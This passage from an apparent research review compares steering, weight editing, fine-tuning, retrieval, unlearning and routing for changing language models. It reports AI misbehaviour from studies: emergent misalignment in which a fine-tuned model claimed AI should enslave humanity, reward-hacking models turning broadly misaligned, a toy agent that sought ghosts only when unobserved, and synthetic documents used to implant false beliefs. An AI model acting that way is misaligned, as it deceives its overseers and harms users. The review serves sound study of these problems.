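which is 1.5 for marks of 2, 2 and 1, and zero if any mark is zero. A model that mentions the bridge constantly but ignores the question therefore gets nothing. The table shows the average scores that Wu and colleagues report.

| Method | Score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, which trains small changes to the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
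| ReFT-r1, a single trained vector | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

The difference between averages was one of the best methods for detecting a concept but one of the weaker ones for producing it. A direction can evidently track a concept closely without being a good way to change it. Stronger steering did not solve the problem, because it always made the models worse at following the instruction.

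Jørgensen and Hansen argue that *AxBench* was unfair to sparse autoencoders because many of their features had poor labels. When they relabelled the features using the tags on Stack Exchange posts and chose a steering strength for each, scores for some sets of topics came close to LoRA's, but prompting remained better. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for products.

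Steering may work better for broad traits than for the narrow concepts in *AxBench*. Xu and colleagues built a successor, SteerEval, that tests the same trait at three levels of detail. For independence of mind, the broadest target is to express autonomy in any way, the next is to express it by describing choices as the person's own, and the narrowest is to use the word "self-authored". The table gives the overall personality scores for Gemma-2-9B, which again combine expression of the trait, adherence to the instruction and fluency.

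| Method (scores out of 4) | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompting | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Difference between averages | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| RePS, a trained vector | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

In SteerEval, simple steering matched prompting on broad personality traits but failed completely on exact wording. This is discouraging for correcting a habit of using particular words, such as the OpenAI models' mentions of goblins, though SteerEval tests adding a word, not removing one.

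Heyman and Vandeputte report less favourable results for simple steering, even for broad traits. They tried to make models evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, and compared the methods at the strength where answers were as coherent as those produced by prompting. The scores are averages over the three traits.

| Method (scores out of 100) | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
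| Persona vector at one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Vectors that imitate prompting, at every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

The persona vectors did better when the researchers accepted less coherent answers, which probably explains much of the disagreement with SteerEval. The last row is a new method from Heyman and Vandeputte, who noticed that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at all at others, whereas a persona vector changes them equally at every token. They trained vectors whose strength depends on the activations at each token, to reproduce the effect of a successful prompt. On one of the *AxBench* tests with the 9-billion-weight Gemma, this method scored 1.120, compared with 1.075 for prompting. So steering can match prompting, but this method must learn from examples of successful prompting, and it acts on every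 layer.

### When steering backfires

An average can hide prompts on which steering does the opposite of what the owner wants. Researchers usually check for this by giving the model two possible answers, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't, and measuring how far the vector shifts its preference between them. Suppose a vector moves the preference 3 points in the right direction on 60 prompts and 1 point in the wrong direction on 40. The average shift is still 1.4 points in the right direction.

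Steering vectors often move a model's behaviour the wrong way. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that this happened for almost half the prompts in many collections, and that some behaviours barely responded to steering at all. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tests whether phrasing the training prompts differently would help. With every phrasing, the share that moved the wrong way was between 29% and 43%. The share depended much more on the behaviour, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives a range of 3% to 50% for individual collections.

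The figures of 29% to 43% include shifts of any size in the wrong direction. A small shift may leave the model's answer unchanged, so a smaller share of users would see a worse answer. Still, an owner who subtracts a flattery vector should expect the model to become slightly more likely to flatter on some prompts.

An owner can partly predict how reliable a steering vector will be. The vector is the average of the differences in activations between pairs of contrasting examples. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* shows that steering works better, and backfires less often, when these differences point in similar directions. The owner can measure this similarity before steering the model, whereas most weight edits have no comparable check. If the differences point in dissimilar directions, the model probably does not represent the behaviour as a single direction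 at that layer.

### What a direction reveals about the system

Turner's conjecture has held up fairly well as a claim about behaviour. Simple vectors change broad traits in language models without retraining, although not on every prompt and sometimes with serious side effects. There is much less evidence that they change anything deeper than behaviour.

Subtracting one average from another always produces a vector, even if the model has no single mechanism for the trait. A flattery vector might combine agreement, praise and a cheerful tone, which often occur together but have different causes. If adding the vector makes the model flatter people, something in it affects flattery, but the test doesn't show which part does, or whether the model uses the same direction when it flatters people without the vector.

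In the maze network, the cheese vector from one maze usually did nothing in another unless the cheese was in nearly the same place. This suggests that subtracting the vector made the network act as if there were no cheese at that spot, rather than reducing a general tendency to seek cheese. It would also explain why adding the vector had so little effect, since the network already detected the cheese. Someone who tested the edit in only one maze might have concluded that the goal was gone, even though moving the cheese would have brought the old behaviour back.

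Language models also seem to tolerate activations they would not normally produce. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the activations of a model steered to be sycophantic with those of a model prompted to be sycophantic. At the layer where they added a single vector, the steered activations were *less* like the prompted ones than unsteered activations were. Later layers partly corrected the difference. Steering can therefore produce sycophantic answers through different internal processing than prompting does.

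This matters most when a trait is a by-product of something else. Suppose training has given a model a general tendency to seek its users' approval, and flattery is one result. Subtracting a flattery vector might stop the compliments but leave the tendency intact, and the model might then be reluctant to report that a user's code had failed its tests. A judge that scored only flattery would miss this and rate the edit as successful.

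## How targeted edits compare with retraining

A formula edit starts from one statement, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of Paris", and changes one or a few layers so that the model ends the sentence with "Paris". Fine-tuning can start from thousands of texts in which the tower's location matters, such as a guidebook, a hotel review or an engineer's report on the foundations. Each text produces its own gradient, and training adds these gradients up to update every weight that isn't frozen.

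Suppose the gradient for text i is s + rᵢ, where s is the part that all the texts share and rᵢ is peculiar to one of them. After n texts, the total is

ns + (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ).

If the r's point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only in proportion to √n, while the shared part grows in proportion to n. With 10,000 texts, the shared part has therefore grown 100 times as much as the rest. This is a rough picture, because the gradients change as the weights move, but it suggests why examples of the consequences help. A change that makes all the texts more likely is probably one that the rest of the network can use. Training also strengthens anything else the texts have in common, such as their tone or their frequent mentions of the Space Needle.

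### Fine-tuning as an editor

Fine-tuning did badly in many older comparisons with specialised editing methods. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that researchers had been running it badly. In editing studies, researchers usually train the model on one fact until it gives the new answer, then move to the next without returning to earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning passes through the whole collection several times. The table compares the results of applying FT-M both ways to 1,000 zsRE questions, with the other settings unchanged.

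| Model | Success, one fact at a time | Success, repeated passes | Generality, one fact at a time | Generality, repeated passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.3% | 99.7% | 67.2% | 91.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1% | 100.0% | 24.6% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 99.8% | 34.6% | 77.6% |

Later facts overwrote earlier ones when researchers trained Llama on five groups of 200 facts in turn. The model retained 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first. With repeated passes over the facts, it retained at least 97% of every group.

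Repeated passes alone did not protect the models' other abilities. Llama averaged 39% on general tests after FT-M, compared with 57% after a method so conservative that it installed only 1% of the facts. Training on several facts at each step recovered much of this loss, as did a better choice of weights. The researchers tried editing 160 places in Llama, and almost all of them gave near-perfect success rates. Changes to early layers carried over best to reworded questions, while changes to later layers did the least harm to general abilities. Changing all the weights at once did so poorly that the researchers dropped it from the study.

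Yang and colleagues' best version, LocFT-BF, therefore changes a small, chosen part of the network, as ROME does, but computes the change by gradient descent on the whole collection of edits. They report that it held up through 100,000 edits and worked on models with up to 72 billion weights. Its success rate was on average 33.7 points higher than the best rival's.

Part of this lead may come from keeping the old requests. LocFT-BF adds each new fact to all the earlier ones and trains again. Liu and colleagues' repair for MEMIT similarly recalculates every edit together from the original weights. Much of the apparent difference in performance between formulas and fine-tuning may therefore depend on whether an editor handles 10,000 requests together or one at a time.

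Fine-tuning also does well when the new information is a passage of ordinary text. In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025), carefully configured fine-tuning beat the editing methods designed for such passages on every score except one. The paper attributes fine-tuning's earlier failures to poor settings.

Some contrary evidence comes from *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that fill in missing words in any order instead of writing from left to right. On one of these models, LLaDA, a version of MEMIT and a restrained form of fine-tuning both scored 0.60 for success on one set of facts. MEMIT scored higher on reworded questions (0.36 against 0.21), though fine-tuning was slightly better at leaving unrelated facts alone.

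*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also found LoRA fine-tuning unstable. After 10 training examples, Llama3-8B answered 25% of questions about the changed facts correctly with AlphaEdit and 16.7% with LoRA. After 1,000 examples, LoRA's score was as low as 12.5%. The questions had four options, so guessing would have scored 25%, and AlphaEdit's score doesn't show that its edits worked. LoRA's lower scores show that it can go wrong, perhaps because the model still preferred the old answers.

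### Teaching one fact with 40,000 documents

All these experiments train on short statements or single passages. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of training on texts that also spell out a claim's consequences. It measured belief depth, which is how far a model treats an implanted claim like something it learned in its original training. A deep belief affects answers on related subjects, survives challenges and resembles genuine knowledge in the model's activations.

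They chose 24 false claims and implanted them in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time.

| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | An uprising against Syria's government failed in December 2024 |
| Event the training data covers | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane |
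| Egregious falsehood | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. This removes some of the ambiguity that Hase and colleagues identified. For the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, they could specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

They then tried three ways of implanting the claim.

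1. Prompting. Claude wrote 20 persuasive prompts, and the researchers kept the one that worked best.
2. AlphaEdit. The researchers broke the description into short statements and edited in each one.
3. Synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model thought up kinds of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then ideas for each kind. It wrote the documents and revised them once. The researchers fine-tuned Llama with LoRA on 40,000 of these and 40,000 ordinary web texts.

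To test generality, researchers gave the models tasks where an implanted claim was relevant but not mentioned. One egregious claim was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. For this claim, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Prompted and fine-tuned models generally applied the implanted claims, though less often in practical tasks when the claim was egregious. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to apply the claims.

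Another claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked what a finance degree should teach, the fine-tuned model recommended psychology and cited the invented research. The model edited with AlphaEdit gave sensible general advice that didn't use the claim. Fine-tuned models also gave the same answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the synthetic documents were in English.

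### Whether the new belief survives a challenge

The prompted and fine-tuned models responded differently when the researchers challenged them. In August 2022, 59% of voters in Kansas rejected an amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution. In the synthetic documents, the amendment passed by 52% to 48%. The researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The fine-tuned model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the other two answered that voters had rejected it.

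Across the 24 claims, this warning weakened the fine-tuned beliefs only slightly but the prompted ones substantially. Fine-tuned models also tended to keep their position through four rounds of argument with another model, and some tried to persuade the other model.

Extra reasoning made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason before it answers, up to about 1,200 tokens to question its knowledge. It reversed its position during this reasoning at most 10% of the time. However, 1,200 tokens is short by current standards, and the researchers acknowledge that future training might make models better at questioning their own knowledge.

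The beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were much weaker. A model fine-tuned on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. When models read both the true and the false description and had to pick the more likely one, neither prompting nor fine-tuning worked well at getting them to pick the false one if it contradicted basic knowledge.

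The fine-tuned models also often accepted the true account over their implanted belief when a simulated web search returned it. The original model accepted a false account from the same search about as readily, so this may reflect deference to search results more than a weakness in the implanted belief. In either case, a model that browses the web may not keep the belief its owner implanted.

### Whether the model represents the claim as true

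The researchers also trained probes on Llama's activations to separate true from false statements about ordinary facts, then applied the probes to the implanted claims. After prompting or fine-tuning, the probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most egregious claims.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that would reveal the implanted claims. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 subjects on which they had not trained it. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. Including implanted truths should stop the probes from simply detecting recent training. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the original training data ended and three of the five about earlier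 events.

The probe may have detected a habit of the document writer, so the difference it found does not prove disbelief. Part of the probe's direction responded to whether something was normal or surprising, and the synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than web text does.

### Why the documents worked

Fine-tuning changed more weights than AlphaEdit did, but that may not be why it worked. Slocum and colleagues also tried rank-one LoRA updates, the kind of change that ROME makes. These did much worse than the usual rank-64 updates after one pass through the documents, but after ten passes they also implanted strong beliefs. A very simple change to the weights can evidently implant a belief if it is trained on enough examples.

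Variety among the documents mattered most for generality. When the researchers kept the total at 40,000 but replaced the documents with paraphrases of the original description, the model answered direct questions roughly as well but did much worse at applying the claim elsewhere. Consistency with the description also mattered, but realistic writing and respected sources made little difference.

Models generally began to adopt the claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and more documents helped with egregious claims. For one egregious claim, about a supposed custom among programmers, the researchers kept the amount of training the same but repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones. The model's agreement with the claim in open-ended questions fell from 80% to 50%.

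An owner can partly predict the outcome from the probability the original model assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. This probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most of the tests.

AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage in this study because it was designed for short facts. "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" is short but doesn't identify the amendment, and adding words to identify it also affects the key that AlphaEdit uses. Giving AlphaEdit many more rewordings of each statement brought no consistent improvement. The study is therefore a poor test of AlphaEdit's intended use, but a fair one for an owner who wants a model to act on a complicated new fact.

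Fine-tuning had its own side effect, which was that the model sometimes brought up the claims it had been trained on where they weren't relevant. One claim concerned Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When a user asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, the model invented a doctor who had lost her sister to ALS and was reviewing the Relyvrio results. Including the web texts in training made such intrusions less common. The researchers reduced them further by putting a marker at the start of each synthetic document and not training the model to predict it. The model then learned the content but brought it up mainly after the marker. Even with both measures, it mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

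### Looking the fact up instead

An owner can also leave the weights alone and store new facts as text. Ren and colleagues tested SCR, a simple system that finds the stored text relevant to a question and adds it to the prompt. SCR beat every weight-editing method they tried. The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B after a long series of zsRE updates.

| Method | Success rate | Generality | Locality | Portability |
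|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 3.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0% | 35.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| SCR | 90.0% | 90.0% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

SCR matched the original model's locality exactly and did best in nearly every setting on a collection of events, each involving several people, places and details. A reasoning model with edited weights often produced the right next word but then returned to the old fact as it reasoned, sometimes inventing an explanation to reconcile the two.

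SCR still failed to draw the right consequence more than half the time. The comparison also doesn't include fine-tuning at its best. Ren and colleagues tested two forms, FT-L and AdaLoRA, and both ended at zero on this model. FT-L, which trains on only the last token of the answer, also failed when Yang and colleagues tested it, but they raised AdaLoRA's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 3.8% to 90.5% by making repeated passes.

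Users may also be able to make the model abandon a retrieved fact by disputing it, since the fact reaches the model through the prompt. This may not matter much for a product that answers questions about changing facts, because its users rarely have a reason to argue.

### What each method costs

These figures come from different models and hardware, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Change | Reported cost |
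|---|---|
| 500 facts with a version of MEMIT | 40 to 70 minutes on one GPU |
| 1,000 examples with AlphaEdit | About 6 hours on one H100 GPU |
| 1,000 examples with an unlearning method | About 12 minutes on one H100 GPU |
| Writing 40,000 documents about one claim | $80 with Claude Haiku 3.5, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano |
| Training Llama 3.3 70B from the start | About 7 million GPU hours |

The first figure comes from *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the next two from Luo and colleagues, and the last from Meta. The price of the documents comes from Slocum and colleagues and excludes the fine-tuning itself. Full retraining would cost about $14 million at an assumed $2 per GPU hour, excluding staff, failed runs and the later training that turns a network into an assistant. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, several hundred thousand times as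 much text as in one of the fine-tuning runs.

Fine-tuning on documents is cheap for one important fact but expensive for thousands. At the Haiku price, 2,000 documents cost $4, so documents for 10,000 facts would cost at least $40,000, or $800,000 with the full 40,000 documents per fact. A formula editor can make 10,000 edits in about a day on one GPU.

Retrieval is slower to run, however, because it adds a search and a longer prompt to each answer. Changing the weights does not slow the model down. Ren and colleagues found no method that was among the fastest both to update and to run.

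An owner who edits a model may also have to repeat the edits after later fine-tuning. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), fine-tuning an edited model on other data weakened the edits in all but four cases. (In one case, fine-tuning GPT-2 XL after 1,000 MEMIT edits raised their success rate by 3.4 points.) AlphaEdit puts its changes in directions that ordinary text hardly uses, but later training does nothing to protect those directions. Companies fine-tune their models repeatedly, so they would have to test old edits after each round.

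### When fine-tuning changes too much

Fine-tuning's ability to generalize is also its main danger. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. About a fifth of the resulting model's answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humanity. OpenAI's goblin references spread in a similar way, from one personality to the rest of the model.

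When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the model learned to write the same code without the wider change, so the code alone does not explain the result. Without that stated reason, the model seems to have learned something about the sort of assistant that would secretly harm a user. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, supports this explanation. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature associated with villainous characters that became more active after such training, and steering with it could increase or reduce the bad behaviour. They could also restore good behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples.

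Applying a persona vector during training can also block much of the effect, as Grant and colleagues found with malicious advice. Another remedy is to change what the training examples imply. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and become more broadly misaligned. Models trained with a prompt stating that cheating was acceptable still learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment largely disappeared.

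Slocum and colleagues found something similar with facts. They began each synthetic document with a warning that its contents were false, but the model still came to believe all but the egregious claims. They then trained it on conversations whose prompt told it to *pretend* that a false description was true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer held the belief. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role rather than what it treats as true. In both cases, the effect of training on the same output depended on the reason the examples gave for it.

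An owner can influence how far the effects of fine-tuning spread, but only after working out what the examples have in common. The fine-tuning data for Betley and colleagues' model contained nothing about enslaving humanity, and a reviewer checking each example would have found only bad code.

### Removing knowledge

Unlearning is the hardest test for both approaches. An editor can add a fact by giving the model one way to reach the new answer, but removing a fact requires blocking every way to reach it, including any that a little further training could restore.

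Luo and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with ReLearn, an unlearning method that trains the model to give a replacement answer. In open-ended tests, ReLearn left some of the old knowledge in place in 35% of cases, compared with 20% for AlphaEdit. ReLearn disturbed related knowledge less often, in 15% of cases compared with 35% for AlphaEdit, partly because it removed less of the old knowledge.

Even a model that no longer gives the old answers may still contain them. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the removed facts and then asked about others. They chose facts that could not be worked out from one another, so a correct answer had to come from knowledge the model already had. The fine-tuning brought back 88% of the original accuracy. With Guo and colleagues' edits to lookup layers, only about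 20% returned, but that result is limited to small groups of athletes.

Better training targets do not seem to solve the problem. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a model to imitate one that had never been trained on the unwanted material, which is about the best target an unlearning method could have. The first model came to behave like the second, but a few steps of further training brought the knowledge back. Gradient descent only has to change the outputs, and suppressing knowledge apparently takes a smaller change than erasing it.

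The surest alternative to editing a model is to keep unwanted knowledge out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, over ten times as much as models protected by existing methods after training. Their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. They could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering gives less protection when a model has a search tool.

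Filtering requires the owner to know before training what the model should not learn. For an owner who finds out later, Lee and colleagues propose applying an unlearning method to the model and then distilling it, which means training a fresh network to reproduce its outputs. The fresh network starts with no hidden knowledge and cannot easily learn what never appears in those outputs. Rebuilding a program from its outputs to remove a watermark or a backdoor uses the same idea.

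A version that needed less computation partly scrambled the unlearned model's weights with noise, then trained the model to recover the behaviour it had just before the noise was added. More noise removed the knowledge more thoroughly but took more training to repair. At the strongest setting, on small tests of language and arithmetic, the result resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% as much computation as training that model.

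## Designing systems so that they can be edited

The editing methods described so far start from a finished system that nobody designed to be edited. A developer who expects to change a behaviour later could instead design the system so that a known part controls that behaviour and little else.

### Choosing where a network learns something

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to control which weights learn from which examples. In the simplest version, the developer reserves a group of weights for virology. The network still uses all its weights to predict the next word in a text about viruses, but training multiplies the gradient for every unreserved weight by zero, so only the reserved weights learn from the text. The developer can delete those weights later.

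One experiment used a model with 303 million weights. Whenever the next word was "California", the researchers let the model learn only through one chosen number in the residual stream of its middle layers. After training, they could make the model write about California by adding to that number. Oregon, Texas and Sacramento were also among the words most closely aligned with it, although the researchers had not restricted learning for those words. Someone editing this model could find the concept without causal tracing or a sparse autoencoder.

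Cloud and colleagues call this spread to unlabelled examples "absorption". They argue that once the reserved weights contain a useful feature, those weights also help the model predict related text. This leaves little error to correct, so training is less likely to build the same feature elsewhere. Absorption could give routing an advantage over filtering the training data, because when a filter misses a document, the whole network learns from it.

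The researchers tested this on a model with 28 million weights by trying to remove its knowledge of children's stories about forests and trees. When they had labelled only some of these stories, routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, even after they retrained the model on 64 of the stories. When they had labelled all of the stories, filtering resisted retraining best. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of text routed.

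A larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, gave a less clear-cut result. The researchers routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons damaged predictions of ordinary web text even more than predictions of virology text, so the researchers briefly trained the model on web text to repair it. They then retrained it on two virology examples. After this, the probability the model gave to the right next token was typically 17% lower than it had originally been for virology text, and 3% lower for ordinary text. The removal was selective, but the model had kept or recovered much of its ability to predict virology text.

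### Reserving weights for biology

Cloud and colleagues applied their masks partway through calculating the gradient, which let some of what the model learned reach other weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe a stricter version called selective gradient masking, developed with Anthropic. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. How they trained the model then depended on the article.

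- For articles labelled as biology, the model used all its weights, but only the reserved ones learned.
- For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
- For everything else, training proceeded as usual.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The table compares the result with two filtered models. The middle columns show how much of its training an ordinary model could have skipped and still predicted the text as well as each of these models, so a high figure means the method removed a lot. The last column shows how many steps of training on biology it took to undo the removal.

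| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge | Steps to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | 10% gain | 325 |
| Filter out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | 15% gain | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of unwanted text, lasted only 50 steps. Filtering improved general knowledge because the researchers replaced the removed articles with others, keeping the amount of training the same. Masking caused a small loss of general knowledge by comparison, though Shilov and colleagues also put the loss at 6%.

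They measured absorption in a separate model trained on English and Spanish stories, with the aim of later removing its Spanish. When they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens. This leakage shrank as the model grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

Strict masking also made the Wikipedia model poor at biology even before the deletion, at the level of an ordinary model that had skipped 85% of its training. This would be a problem for a developer who also wants to offer a full version to medical researchers, though not for one who only wants the biology gone. With looser masking, the equivalent share of skipped training was 30% before the deletion and 88% afterwards.

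### From one removable part to several

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 800 million weights four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Because the developer can switch each module on or off, one training run produces 16 versions of the model, whereas filtering the training data would need a separate run for each. The general weights still learned from about half of the specialist batches, because isolating a subject completely makes the model worse at it.

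The method matched filtering closely in models of up to 5 billion weights, including after a small amount of retraining on the removed subject. Removal set larger models back further relative to ordinary models of the same size, but Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A simpler alternative, training a filtered model and then adding each subject back with LoRA, did about as well in the main tests. The modules did better than this alternative when the researchers switched on several subjects at once or labelled only half the data.

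*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related design that isolates what a model learns from individual sources. A model built this way averaged 56.0% on four general tests, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary transformer of the same size, so isolation does not have to reduce general ability, at least in small models.

None of this work tested a current commercial model. Anthropic reports in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not tried the modular method at the scale of its leading models or applied it to any version of Claude. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not what they can do for a user. Roland and colleagues also leave open how to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions, a step every chatbot goes through.

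### Adding removable parts to a finished model

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to deployed scale, on three models already released to the public, including ones with 26 and 35 billion weights. All three are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router picks eight of them for each token.

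The REX method adds eight experts to every layer. These start as copies of the experts that the model uses much more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts and ordinary text updates only the old ones, while the router learns to send each kind of text to the matching experts. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses RMU to suppress any hazardous knowledge that remains.

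The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that each model answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Original | After REX | REX, after more training | After RMU alone | RMU, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

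These are impressive results for models that nobody had designed to make removal easy, but deleting the experts was not always the main cause. On Intern-S2, the deletion lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU cleanup caused the rest of the drop. Removal also reduced general ability somewhat. Qwen3.5's MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, with most of the loss in biology and health. When Jin and colleagues removed cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4, its school mathematics score fell from 71.4% to 53.6%, though later training restored most of it.

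The columns for further training also favour REX. Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back before this training and deleted them again afterwards, so the deletion could remove much of the relearned knowledge. Someone who downloads the public version does not have those experts, so anything they teach the model will stay in the weights they do have. The comparison therefore shows that a developer can keep training the model without bringing the knowledge back, but not that an outsider would find it hard to restore.

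### What routing cannot do

All these methods require the developer to name the unwanted material before the training that separates it. This is reasonable for virology, but nobody at OpenAI would have thought to reserve neurons for goblins. The methods also can only delete whole subjects. A developer who wants to correct one fact about viruses still has to edit the virology weights in one of the usual ways.

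Separating subjects inside a model might make that kind of editing easier. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) describes six models that used selective gradient masking for different proportions of their training, so the overlap between biology and other subjects varies from model to model. It concludes that more overlap leads to more collateral damage from later unlearning.

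Routing may also work for goals, though the evidence comes from a toy experiment. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent that could walk to either a diamond or a ghost on a small grid. They wanted it to go only to the diamond, but they could check which one it had reached only some of the time. When they could, they sent the update to one of two experts, depending on where the agent had ended up. After training, they used only the diamond expert. With labels available 5% of the time, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided ghosts when the researchers could check and sought out nearby ones when they could not.

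### Networks with few connections

Routing separates subjects that somebody has named. Another approach is to simplify the whole network so that an editor can find any behaviour in it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then affect only a few others, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

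To find the parts behind a behaviour, the researchers froze as many parts as they could at their average values without stopping the model from performing the task. They did this for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to close a string. The remaining circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including those nine. To reverse the model's choice of mark, an editor could look for a connection whose sign could be flipped, then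 check the 32 connections outside the circuit for side effects. In an ordinary transformer, an editor would have to check thousands of connections for each neuron.

Understanding a circuit also let Gao and colleagues predict mistakes, which editors of ordinary networks mostly cannot do. One model decides how many brackets to close at the end of a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

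Most of the tests either disabled parts of the network or changed activations. Disabling the few parts in a task's circuit ruined the model's performance on that task, as expected. The researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps called bridges to translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar attempt to make it write a colon instead of starting a new line had a weaker effect. These results suggest that a readable sparse model could guide edits to an unreadable network, but the interventions were a form of steering and do not show how well a permanent change to a sparse model's weights would work.

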